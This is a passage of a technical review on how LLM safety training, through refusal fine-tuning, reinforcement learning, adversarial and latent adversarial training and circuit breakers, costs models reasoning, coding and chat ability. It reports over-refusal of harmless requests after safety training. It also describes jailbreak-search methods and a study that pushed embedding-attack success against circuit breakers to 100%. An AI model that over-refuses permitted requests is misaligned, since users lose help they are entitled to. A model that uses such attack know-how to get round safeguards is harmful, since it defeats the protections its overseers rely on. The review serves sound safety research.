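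The evidence so far is weak, but it doesn't favor the prediction. Qwen2.5-14B has a width of 5,120, which should cut accidental overlap by 30% compared with the 7B model. Yet in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, safety-only SFT lowered the 14B model's MMLU score from 75.5% to 45.2%, while the 7B model lost three points. On MATH-500, the 14B model lost 15 points and the 7B model lost 11. Nobody measured the angles in that experiment, and refusals or badly formatted answers could account for much of the MMLU loss. Zhu and colleagues measured angles in two sizes of Qwen and found the strongest conflict in the larger one, with a cosine of −0.75 compared with −0.23 in the 3B model. Random directions in spaces that large would typically have cosines of only about 0.02, so if these measurements are sound, accidental overlap explains very little of the conflict.

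## Why does it matter who wrote the training answers?

Two sets of training answers can contain refusals of exactly the same requests and still reduce a model's other abilities by very different amounts. The loss tends to be larger when the model would rarely have written such answers itself, because training then has to change its style and habits of reasoning as well as which requests it refuses.

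### The cost of someone else's wording

Supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest on the words to which the model gave the lowest probability. If the model gave a word probability p, the push on that word's output score is proportional to 1 − p, so a word at 0.02 gets a push almost ten times as strong as a word at 0.9. Answers written by people or other models differ from the model's own in their openings, layouts and ways of reasoning, so they contain many low-probability words that have nothing to do with safety. Researchers call this mismatch between the training answers and the model's own a distribution shift.

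The KL divergence of the new model from the old can be split to show what the wording costs:

divergence = −ln(chance that the old model refuses) + (divergence of the new refusals from the old model's own refusals)

Suppose a model refuses a request 10% of the time, in many different wordings, and gives the developer's exact refusal once in a million replies. If training makes it always refuse in its usual mix of wordings, the second part is zero and the total is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If training makes it always give the developer's exact refusal, the total is −ln 0.000001, or 13.8, which is 11.5 higher even though the model is no safer. *ThinkSafe* uses this kind of argument to recommend training on the model's own safe replies. To get these replies, its researchers add a refusal instruction to each harmful prompt and discard any reply that a moderation model classifies as unsafe.

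A short part of a reply determines whether the model refuses. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy that had a safety instruction in its prompt. On 500 harmful requests, their predictions differed most for the first ten tokens, especially openers such as "Sure" and "Here", and the gap faded after the thirtieth. *EOPSA* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with about 8% of tokens carrying 80% of the training signal. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so most of a long safety answer written by another model teaches style.

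### Does safety training shorten a model's reasoning?

Every example in DirectRefusal, the short-refusal dataset from Huang and colleagues, trains the model to stop thinking after one sentence. The model could then do the same on geometry problems.

Reasoning gets shorter after safety training, though the best measurements come from other datasets. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on SafeChain and on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

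| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning tokens on GPQA | GPQA (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7,554 | 57.33 | 77.50 |
| After STAR-1 | 3,449 | 57.33 | 71.25 |
| After SafeChain | 5,105 | 52.28 | 66.25 |

STAR-1's reasoning usually takes four to eight paragraphs, which is long for a refusal but short compared with a GPQA solution. Training on it cut the model's reasoning on GPQA by more than half without changing accuracy. SafeChain shortened the reasoning less but hurt performance more on both tests. So some of the original reasoning was evidently unnecessary, and the number of tokens lost is a poor predictor of the ability lost.

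Short safety reasoning isn't necessarily bad training material either. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that short reasoning could make models about as safe as long reasoning did. But its short examples still identify the danger and explain the refusal. One, for instance, describes ricin as a highly toxic biological weapon. Training on a fixed sentence that fits any request gives the model no reason to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

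### RL's Razor

In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just written, so it isn't trained on wording unlike its own. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this also protects old skills. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. None of these tasks was safety training.

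The reinforcement learning rewarded correct results and included no explicit KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks stayed nearly flat as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores only by losing old skills, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. Versions with 7 and 14 billion weights started out more capable but showed the same trade-off on the chemistry task. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's hidden states less. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, their similarity to the original model's was 0.94 after reinforcement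 learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means no change.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a simplified experiment. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even number, and any odd digit for an odd number. One supervised run labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, which forced the network away from other correct answers it already tended to give. Reinforcement learning favored those existing answers instead.

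How much the network forgot about clothing depended closely on the divergence of the old network from the new one, measured only on the digits. A single curve fitted both training methods with an R² of 0.96, so it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change had R² values between 0.34 and 0.58, and measures of activation change about 0.5. For the language models, the R² for divergence was 0.71. Divergence is an attractive predictor because a developer can calculate it without knowing which old skills to test.

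Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out the "oracle" labels for the toy task, which were the fully correct labels that required the least divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. If that carries over to language models, reinforcement learning is not uniquely able to protect old skills, and a developer could get the same benefit by choosing better training answers.

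### Retaining by Doing

The language-model experiments in *RL's Razor* changed two things at once, because the supervised models learned from answers that were both fixed and written by another model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, on MMLU questions or on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. One supervised version used answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model, and another used correct answers that each model had written before training began.

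Reinforcement learning again caused far less forgetting. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on MMLU, supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers lowered its average score on other tasks by 38.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 0.2 points. Reinforcement learning also improved the MMLU score more, by 14.6 points compared with 11.1.

But training on a model's own answers often caused severe forgetting too. Forgetting fell to little or none when the model wrote a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass through the data. So it matters when the answers were written, as well as who wrote them. A model changes as it trains, and presumably its old answers gradually stop resembling what it would now write.

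Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. The two supervised versions illustrate how loose the link is. The table shows results for the smallest model in each family.

| Model and new task | Divergence, own answers | Points lost | Divergence, larger model's answers | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
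| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 |

In four of the six rows, the version with the larger divergence forgot less. The divergences are rough estimates from 100 examples each, and pooling tasks with different scales probably lowers the overall correlation. Still, reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six rows. Divergence seems useful for distinguishing reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning but poor for ranking two supervised datasets, and a developer choosing between sets of refusals would want it for the ranking.

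### Safety answers in the model's own words

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to safety data. They had the model they were about to train rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewritten passage was too long or mentioned the rewriting task, they kept the original. They then fine-tuned the model on the result with the same settings as for the original data.

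They tried this with three datasets, DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. R1-ACT includes reasoning to determine whether each request is harmful. In the table, the reasoning score is the average of the scores on GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and the safety score is the average share of safe replies on three tests.

| s1.1-7B | MATH-500 | Reasoning average | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 81.4 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
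| DirectRefusal, original | 10.2 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 65.6 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1, original | 54.3 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 64.4 | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT, original | 20.0 | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 59.0 | 42.3 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the answers in DirectRefusal recovered about three-quarters of the lost reasoning score but slightly lowered safety. Most of that drop came from jailbreak prompts, where the share of safe replies fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. R1-ACT gives the cleanest comparison, because rewriting its answers doubled the reasoning score without changing the average safety score. On the larger s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning average from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original answers, but only to 60.1 with rewritten ones. Safety was again slightly lower with the rewritten answers.

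Longer thinking doesn't obviously explain the recovery. In the sample that Xie and colleagues print, the rewritten thought is "For safety, I must not answer this question", which is hardly longer than the original. Rewriting may have helped by adding variety, which is a simpler explanation than matching the model's style. The original dataset repeats one sentence a thousand times, and a model asked to rephrase it that often should produce some different wordings. A useful control would be to have a different model do the rephrasing, which would add variety without using the trained model's own words.

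Repetition did some of the harm. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B went from refusing none of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in the XSTest test to refusing about half, often with the stock sentence. Xie and colleagues think the same habit explains why the model's answers to mathematics problems shared so little wording with the answers it gave before this training. If so, refusals account for part of the drop in its MATH-500 score, though Xie and colleagues didn't count them.

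They also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. As the share went from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's mathematics answers became more similar to the original model's. The link between accuracy and similarity is partly automatic, however, because a model that refuses a problem or gets it wrong will write something different from one that solves it.

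The amount of data mattered as well. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the safety average from 38.3 to 89.3, and most of the remaining examples seem to have added little safety. Larger sets of the original examples steadily reduced reasoning accuracy. Training on only ten DirectRefusal examples still made the model refuse about half the XSTest prompts, so using few examples doesn't prevent over-refusal.

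Mao and colleagues keep even more of the model's own text. They found that reasoning models often recognize that a request is harmful but then produce reasoning that justifies answering it. In one version of their method, the original model adds a self-check to its flawed reasoning, and training covers only the self-check and the final answer. In the second version, the model rewrites only the faulty part of its reasoning. The second version lowered Qwen3-32B's average reasoning score from 85.77 to 84.91, while STAR-1 lowered it to 76.95. It also made the model safer than STAR-1 did, with an average attack success rate of 6.13% against 14.88%, so weaker safety training can't explain the smaller loss. But the datasets also differ in size, since Mao and colleagues started from 15,000 harmful requests and STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples.

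Fu and colleagues tested whether fixed answers are a problem in safety training even when the model wrote them. In their on-policy method, the model writes a reply, and training moves each token's probabilities toward those of a frozen copy with a safety instruction in its prompt. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own stored answers, using prompts from the same dataset. The on-policy method gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning in all five models, with the largest gains, 8.85 and 5.49 points, in two small ones. However, *ThinkSafe* reports that supervised fine-tuning on stored, self-written answers made Qwen3-0.6B safer than reinforcement learning did, with comparable reasoning and in about a seventh of the time. Generating new answers throughout training may therefore bring only a modest benefit when the stored answers are already in the model's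 own words.

### SAVeR² and plain reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning looks less protective when the new task is safety. SAVeR², the method that Sun, Liu and colleagues developed, is on-policy for most of its training, but it includes several other protections. It begins with light supervised fine-tuning on 100 safety examples. The model then writes four replies to each prompt, and GPT-4o grades replies to harmful requests on four points:

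- whether the reasoning identifies the danger
- whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content
- whether the two agree
- whether the answer offers useful advice along with the refusal

The same training steps include mathematics problems, which a program grades by checking the final answer, and coding problems, which it grades by running the code. Sun, Liu and colleagues call all these rewards verifiable, but the term fits the safety grades only loosely because they come from GPT-4o, although it agreed with human graders at least 90% of the time. The researchers also remove the part of each safety step that conflicts with the reasoning gradient.

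The experiment compared SAVeR² with supervised training on STAR-1 and with three reinforcement-learning methods. Two of these, the standard algorithms PPO and GRPO, used a single reward for a safe response. The third, Alpha-Align, was designed specifically for safety. Ability is the average score on the same five mathematics, coding and knowledge tests as before.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7B ability | 7B safety | 14B ability |
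|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 65.50 | 44.03 | 73.35 |
| STAR-1 (supervised) | 61.46 | 82.77 | 68.70 |
| GRPO | 61.75 | 78.65 | 72.49 |
| PPO | 62.10 | 83.50 | 72.21 |
| Alpha-Align | 59.95 | 67.75 | 64.36 |
| SAVeR² | 64.82 | 92.80 | 73.84 |

SAVeR² was the safest method and had the smallest loss of ability at 7 billion weights. At 1.5 billion weights, ability rose slightly, from 45.94 to 47.39, while safety rose from 30.98 to 82.66. But training a model on its own answers can't fully explain the smaller loss, because plain GRPO and PPO do this too, and the 7-billion-weight model lost almost as much ability with them as with supervised training.

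The ability scores also don't measure a serious side effect, the refusal of harmless requests. The safety scores for the 7-billion-weight SAVeR² model match those of a version that refused 47.67% of harmless requests on three over-refusal tests, up from 4.67% before training. Adding rewards for answering harmless requests cut this to 22.33% but lowered average safety on two tests from 98.99 to 96.05.

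Sun, Liu and colleagues also measured divergence and found that their model moved far from the original on safety prompts, throughout the reply, but barely moved on general ones. Going by the curve in *RL's Razor*, such a large divergence on the new task should have meant a lot of forgetting. The model avoided this, probably because its training also included mathematics and coding.

### Why the results seem to conflict

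The reward is one likely reason. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers, so a model that stopped reasoning carefully about mathematics would have received less reward. A reward for safe replies doesn't penalize that change. If all the training prompts are harmful, a model that refuses everything scores as well as one that refuses only what it should. Reinforcement learning may lead to the solution closest to the original model on the training prompts, but that solution is not necessarily the closest on algebra.

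Safety training may also require a bigger change in the model's behavior than the tasks in the other studies. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, even reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did. Rare refusals are a practical problem too, because GRPO learns from differences in reward among replies to the same prompt. If a model refuses a jailbreak 1% of the time, there is a 96% chance that all four of its replies will comply, leaving no difference to learn from. The supervised warm-up in SAVeR² helps by making refusals more common before reinforcement learning starts.

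The effect of training length is harder to assess. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate and other settings and compared the best trade-offs. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning with a low learning rate caused less forgetting but did not reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data. The safety comparisons mostly report one run per method, so a method may appear to preserve ability only because its settings changed the model less.

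Comparing training methods fairly requires models that are equally safe. In *EOPSA*, GRPO lowered Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average from 62.79 to 60.03, and supervised training on STAR-1 lowered it to 57.28. But the GRPO model was also less safe, scoring 83.66 against 88.31, so some of its advantage may come from having learned less. The closest match in the SAVeR² comparison is between PPO and STAR-1 at 7 billion weights, with safety scores of 83.50 and 82.77. PPO lost 3.4 points of ability and STAR-1 lost 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of these safety studies repeats the design of *RL's Razor*, which would mean running each method many times and comparing ability at the same level of safety.

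## What does training against jailbreaks cost?

Ordinary refusal training uses a fixed set of harmful requests. To train against jailbreaks, which is also called robustness training, developers alter a harmful request, or the activations it produces, to make the model comply, and then train the model to refuse anyway. The reported losses range from a fraction of a point on MMLU to 75 points on a measure of chat quality.

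### An attack inside the training loop

The standard method, adversarial training, comes from image recognition. Each round starts with an inner search for the change to a request, δ, that makes a harmful answer most likely while the model's weights stay fixed. The outer update then holds δ fixed and changes the weights so that the model refuses the altered request. The next search targets the updated model, so the training examples adapt to its remaining weaknesses.

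Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the loss for the outer update as

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ)

where x is the harmful request. The first term, the toward loss, falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The second, the away loss, falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The search is essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Google's small Gemma model with one of their methods but left out the attack, the model became no harder to jailbreak.

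### Changing the text, the embeddings or the activations

One way to find an attack is to search for words to add to the request. This is slow because text can't change gradually, so the program has to try many combinations of tokens. R2D2, an early text-based method, needed 2,570 passes through the model to build one training example. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that short attacks are enough for training. Adding 20 tokens to each request during training cut the success rate by at least 30% for attacks that added up to 120 tokens.

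Continuous adversarial training searches for attacks by altering embeddings instead of text. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before any other processing. The search moves each embedding by at most a set distance, called the radius, in whatever direction makes the harmful answer more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues needed only 20 passes through the model per example. The altered embeddings generally match no real token, so nobody could type such an attack, but models trained this way also became better at resisting attacks made of ordinary text.

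Latent adversarial training alters the hidden activations. In one version, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, subtract part of the refusal direction from the activations of a harmful request:

h′ = h − λ · (m ⊙ d)

Here d is the refusal direction, and λ sets the strength of the attack. The mask m keeps the entries of d that vary least between examples and sets the others to zero, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If h is (5, 2), d is (4, 1), m is (1, 0) and λ is 1, the altered activation is (1, 2). Training then teaches the model to refuse even without that part of the refusal signal.

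Whether the training attacks alter a prompt's text or its embeddings affects which attacks the model can resist. *MixAT* (2025) combines both kinds in training and reports that models trained on only one generalize less well.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, do without the search. They reason that a model has to represent harmful content internally in order to write it, whichever jailbreak led to it. So they train on harmful text directly and push its activations away from their old values, using the loss

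max(0, cosine of h_old and h_new)

Suppose the old activation was (3, 4). If it stays the same, the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training moves it to (4, −3), which is perpendicular, the loss is zero. Moving it on to (−3, −4) would lower the cosine to −1 but leave the loss at zero, so the loss doesn't push the activation past perpendicular. After this training, the model often produces nonsense when it starts to write something harmful.

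A second loss, the retain loss, is the distance between old and new activations on ordinary conversations. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues added refusals to these conversations. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting the harmful activations and ends with the two losses weighted equally. It takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one data-centre processor, and changes the model only through LoRA.

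### How ordinary abilities can suffer

The altered requests may overlap with harmless ones. A large enough change to a question about killing a person could make its activations look like those of a similar but harmless question about killing a computer process. This risk is especially clear with latent attacks that remove the refusal direction, because they erase part of what distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and the model is then trained to refuse the result.

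Yi and colleagues observed this kind of overlap. Before training, harmless requests that sounded dangerous had activations similar to those of other harmless requests. After training, their activations lay between those of the harmless and harmful groups, and Mistral 7B's refusal rate on these requests rose from 22.5% to 83.1%. Shifting such activations back while the model is running reduced the refusal rate to 45.0%, but raised the success rate of the strongest attack from 10.7% to 26.4%.

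A larger radius makes overlap more likely. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) varied the radius from 0 to 0.1 and found that Vicuna 7B's chat quality fell rapidly as the radius grew. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius and another setting for Gemma, and their most extreme versions were very hard to jailbreak but had no useful ability left.

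Adversarial training can also keep changing the weights long after the model has learned to refuse, because the away loss has no lower limit. This loss depends on the logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer. If that probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, its logarithm falls from −4.6 to −9.2, so the loss drops a lot even though the model was already very unlikely to give the answer.

### Utility losses and cut-offs

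Most methods therefore add a utility loss, which is the usual training loss on ordinary conversations. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how much this loss matters in SafeMLLM, their adversarial training method for models that process images and text. They trained three 13-billion-weight models with and without the utility loss. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the models' answers to 100 harmless questions about images on a scale from 1 to 10.

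| Model | With utility loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v4 | 6.81 | 2.10 |
| InstructBLIP | 7.34 | 1.97 |
| LLaVA | 7.45 | 7.29 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the drops of up to 5.37 points to the models refusing many harmless questions. If they are right, the scores are weak evidence of whether the models could still interpret an image. LLaVA's scores barely changed, perhaps because its language model had already received safety training, so the new training had less to change.

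A cut-off reduces the pressure once the model is safe enough. For a toward or away loss L′ and a cut-off c, the new loss is

- L′ while L′ is above c
- 0.999c + 0.001L′ once L′ is at or below c

Below the cut-off, the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its normal size. Xhonneux et al. and Fu and Wang both print the inequality in the opposite direction, but that would weaken the loss while the model was still unsafe, so this report uses the direction that fits their stated purpose.

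Xhonneux and colleagues set the cut-offs at 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss. If each loss covers a whole answer, the training signal weakens once the refusal reaches a probability of 61% and the harmful answer falls to 0.7%. Fu and Wang found these settings too strict and used 1 and −3, which correspond to 37% and 5%. The looser settings improved chat quality in four of six models. Vicuna gained 13 points, but Llama 3.1 lost almost seven. Fu and Wang don't report attack success at the stricter settings, so the looser ones may also have made the models easier to jailbreak.

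CAPO, a second method from Xhonneux and colleagues, has a stopping point built into its loss and needs no ordinary data. If h measures how far training has widened the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer, the loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.25, the target is 2, and the penalty is the same for overshooting to 5 as for falling short at −1. On standard knowledge tests, Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini lost no more ability with CAPO than with the method that used ordinary data.

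### Continuous adversarial training in six models

Fu and Wang tested the continuous method with both counterweights, and also a variant called ER-CAT, which evens out the strengths of the different directions in the matrix of token embeddings. They measured chat quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The win rate is adjusted for length, and 50% means the two are equally good. In the table, attack success is the average over their six jailbreak methods.

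| Model | Win rate before | Attack success before | Win rate, continuous | Attack success, continuous | Win rate, ER-CAT | Attack success, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9 | 60.1 | 36.7 | 7.6 | 65.1 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 | 59.8 | 15.8 | 4.9 | 29.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7 | 21.2 | 67.5 | 12.4 | 65.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0 | 20.5 | 45.7 | 2.1 | 29.7 | 2.5 |
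| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1 | 53.8 | 77.1 | 12.5 | 74.1 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0 | 21.7 | 41.8 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 6.3 |

Every model became much harder to jailbreak, but continuous training lowered win rates by 14 to 75 points. The loss is surprisingly large given that seven of every eight training examples were ordinary conversations. Tülu 3 had a similar share of ordinary data and showed no clear loss, though its developers used different tests and added the safety data earlier in training. Fu and Wang also trained every model to give the same one-sentence refusal. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, fixed refusals did more damage than varied ones.

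Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT balances safety and utility better than the ordinary method. Their results support this for four of the models. With Llama 3.1, however, ER-CAT lowered the win rate by 16 points more and left attack success slightly higher, and with Gemma it was marginally worse on both measures. The safety loss also had a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in the ordinary method, so the higher win rates for Vicuna and Mistral may come partly from the lower weight.

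An AlpacaEval win rate measures how well a model answers general requests. It may miss losses in mathematics or code, and Fu and Wang ran no tests of either. Refusals or clumsy answers would also lower a win rate, so Mistral's 75-point fall doesn't mean that it lost most of its mathematical ability. Qwen's win rate fell less, but it could still have become much worse at programming.

Researchers also usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model can therefore refuse most requests in chat and still do well on the test. The R2D2 model, for instance, refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the request began "Could you please". Its training data was mostly blunt commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse blunt phrasing as well as harmful content. Polite wording also got it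 to answer harmful requests.

### Testing circuit breakers

Circuit breakers did much less damage in the original tests. Attack success in the table is the average over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. MT-Bench scores chat answers out of 10.

| Test | Mistral 7B before | Mistral 7B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1 | 58.9 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 44.1 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
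| HellaSwag (choosing a likely ending) | 84.8 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Attack success | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Scores on school mathematics held steady, and in a separate test Llama's score for using software tools rose from 74.8 to 76.0. The drops of about two points on HellaSwag are probably not due to chance, because that test has around 10,000 questions. Llama also refused 31 of 500 ordinary requests, up from 11 before training. Zou and colleagues didn't test programming.

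Stronger versions of this training reduce capability more. When Zou and colleagues pushed Mistral's harmful activations towards a random direction, a smaller set of attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 7.0% for the standard method, but the MT-Bench score was 7.1 instead of 7.5. Leaving refusals out of the data used to preserve Llama's existing behavior also made the model safer but less capable.

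An independent test by Yi and colleagues also found small side effects. Circuit breakers lowered Llama 3's MMLU score from 62.6% to 61.2% and left its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, almost unchanged. Refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests rose from 10.0% to 13.3%. Yi and colleagues gave no attack success rate for this model because its replies to jailbreaks were so often repetitive or meaningless. The method is partly meant to produce such replies, but they make the model hard to compare with one that politely refuses.

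The safety gain may be smaller than it first appeared. Zou and colleagues had reported that attacks that alter the embeddings directly succeeded 9.6% of the time against Llama and 15.7% against Mistral. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate to 100% with a few simple changes to such attacks. These attacks require access to the model's internals, and Schwinn cautions that the result might not carry over to more realistic attacks.

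Zou and colleagues also tested a small classifier that monitors the model's activations, leaving the weights unchanged. When the classifier detects harmful content, it stops the reply and substitutes a refusal, so any loss of ability comes only from false alarms. When the classifier and circuit breakers refused ordinary requests at similar rates, average attack success on five tests was 14.3% for Mistral and 6.8% for Llama with the classifier, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% with circuit breakers. However, the attackers didn't know about the classifier and didn't try to fool it.

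### Does it cost more than refusal training at equal safety?

None of these studies settles this question, because none compares a broad range of abilities across methods that make models equally safe. Yi and colleagues come closest. They applied refusal training and several kinds of latent adversarial training to the same models. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, with attack success averaged over plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack.

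| Training | Attack success | MMLU | TriviaQA | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 62.6 | 52.4 | 10.0 |
| Refusal training | 24.8 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 18.6 |
| Latent, no specific target | 21.6 | 63.0 | 51.1 | 37.2 |
| Latent, refusal direction removed | 18.8 | 62.4 | 52.7 | 29.2 |
| Latent, aimed at a harmful answer | 5.1 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 44.6 |

The untargeted latent method and refusal training are the most closely matched on safety. Their MMLU scores are almost the same, but the latent method refused twice as many harmless requests. It also scored almost nine points lower on TriviaQA, mainly because refusal training raised that score well above the original model's. A gain that large probably reflects a change in how the model answers.

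The extra side effects didn't appear consistently in other models. Yi and colleagues compared refusal training with the method that removes the refusal direction on Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The two methods' MMLU scores differed by at most about a point, and their rates of refusing harmless requests differed by at most four points. Refusal training was slightly safer on Mistral and Qwen2, and the other method was safer on Gemma.

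*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for over-refusal on Llama 3, with rates of 39.5% for refusal training, 28.5% for latent adversarial training and 16.5% for circuit breakers. Circuit breakers also had a lower rate than refusal training in the other three models tested. Differences in the training data and test prompts could explain the conflict with Yi and colleagues' results, since "refusal training" can refer to training on many different datasets.

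Equal safety is also hard to define. Refusal training may match adversarial training on plain requests but never match it against a strong attack. For Llama 3, one attack succeeded 87.4% of the time after refusal training and 12.9% after the targeted latent method. Perhaps no amount of ordinary refusal training can close that gap, in which case the extra over-refusal is a side effect of protection that refusal training can't provide.

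A fair comparison would use models that are equally safe against attacks designed for each method, and would test a wider range of abilities. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) sets a better example than most earlier work because it tests knowledge, mathematics, coding, tool use and over-refusal alongside jailbreaks. Such tests are especially important for reasoning models, which suffered some of the worst losses from refusal training. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that its method makes reasoning models harder to attack without reducing their utility, but the studies with detailed scores here used models without long reasoning training.

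## Why do maths, code and languages suffer unequally?

Safety fine-tuning rarely lowers every score by the same amount. Mathematics scores often fall further than scores on short programming tests, and the size of the drop differs between human languages. Some of these gaps reflect real differences in lost ability, while others arise because one test requires longer answers than another, or because its questions look more like requests the model has learned to refuse.

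### Mathematics and code

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, safety-only training reduced MATH-500 scores by a larger percentage than HumanEval scores in five of six runs, although Mistral still lost nearly half its HumanEval score in one of them.

A loss can easily go undetected on HumanEval, because its problems need only short functions and a real drop of three or four points could be mistaken for noise. The loss is clearer on harder programming problems. The next table gives the mathematics and coding scores of the two *SafeChain* models after training on GPT-3.5's answers, which contain no long reasoning.

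| Test (% correct) | R1-7B before | R1-7B after | R1-8B before | R1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 81.0 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 51.2 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 38.9 | 48.9 | 28.3 | 28.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder coding problems) | 39.3 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 17.4 |

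Both models lost more than half their score on LiveCodeBench, a far larger share than on any of the mathematics tests. On the two easier coding tests, their scores rose or held steady. The losses therefore differed most between easy and hard programs, with mathematics in between.

The HumanEval gains may come partly from a repetition penalty, which Jiang and colleagues used only on the coding tests. The penalty makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. Code constantly reuses the same names, so the penalty could lower scores more for a model that reasons at length before writing its program than for one that answers straight away.

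Coding losses were smaller in other experiments. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that even LoRA left a small gap on AIME and on stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP, especially in their 14-billion-weight model. With SAVeR², a 7-billion-weight model lost six points on LiveCodeBench but did not get worse at maths. Safety training can lower scores in both subjects, but neither always suffers more.

### Tool use

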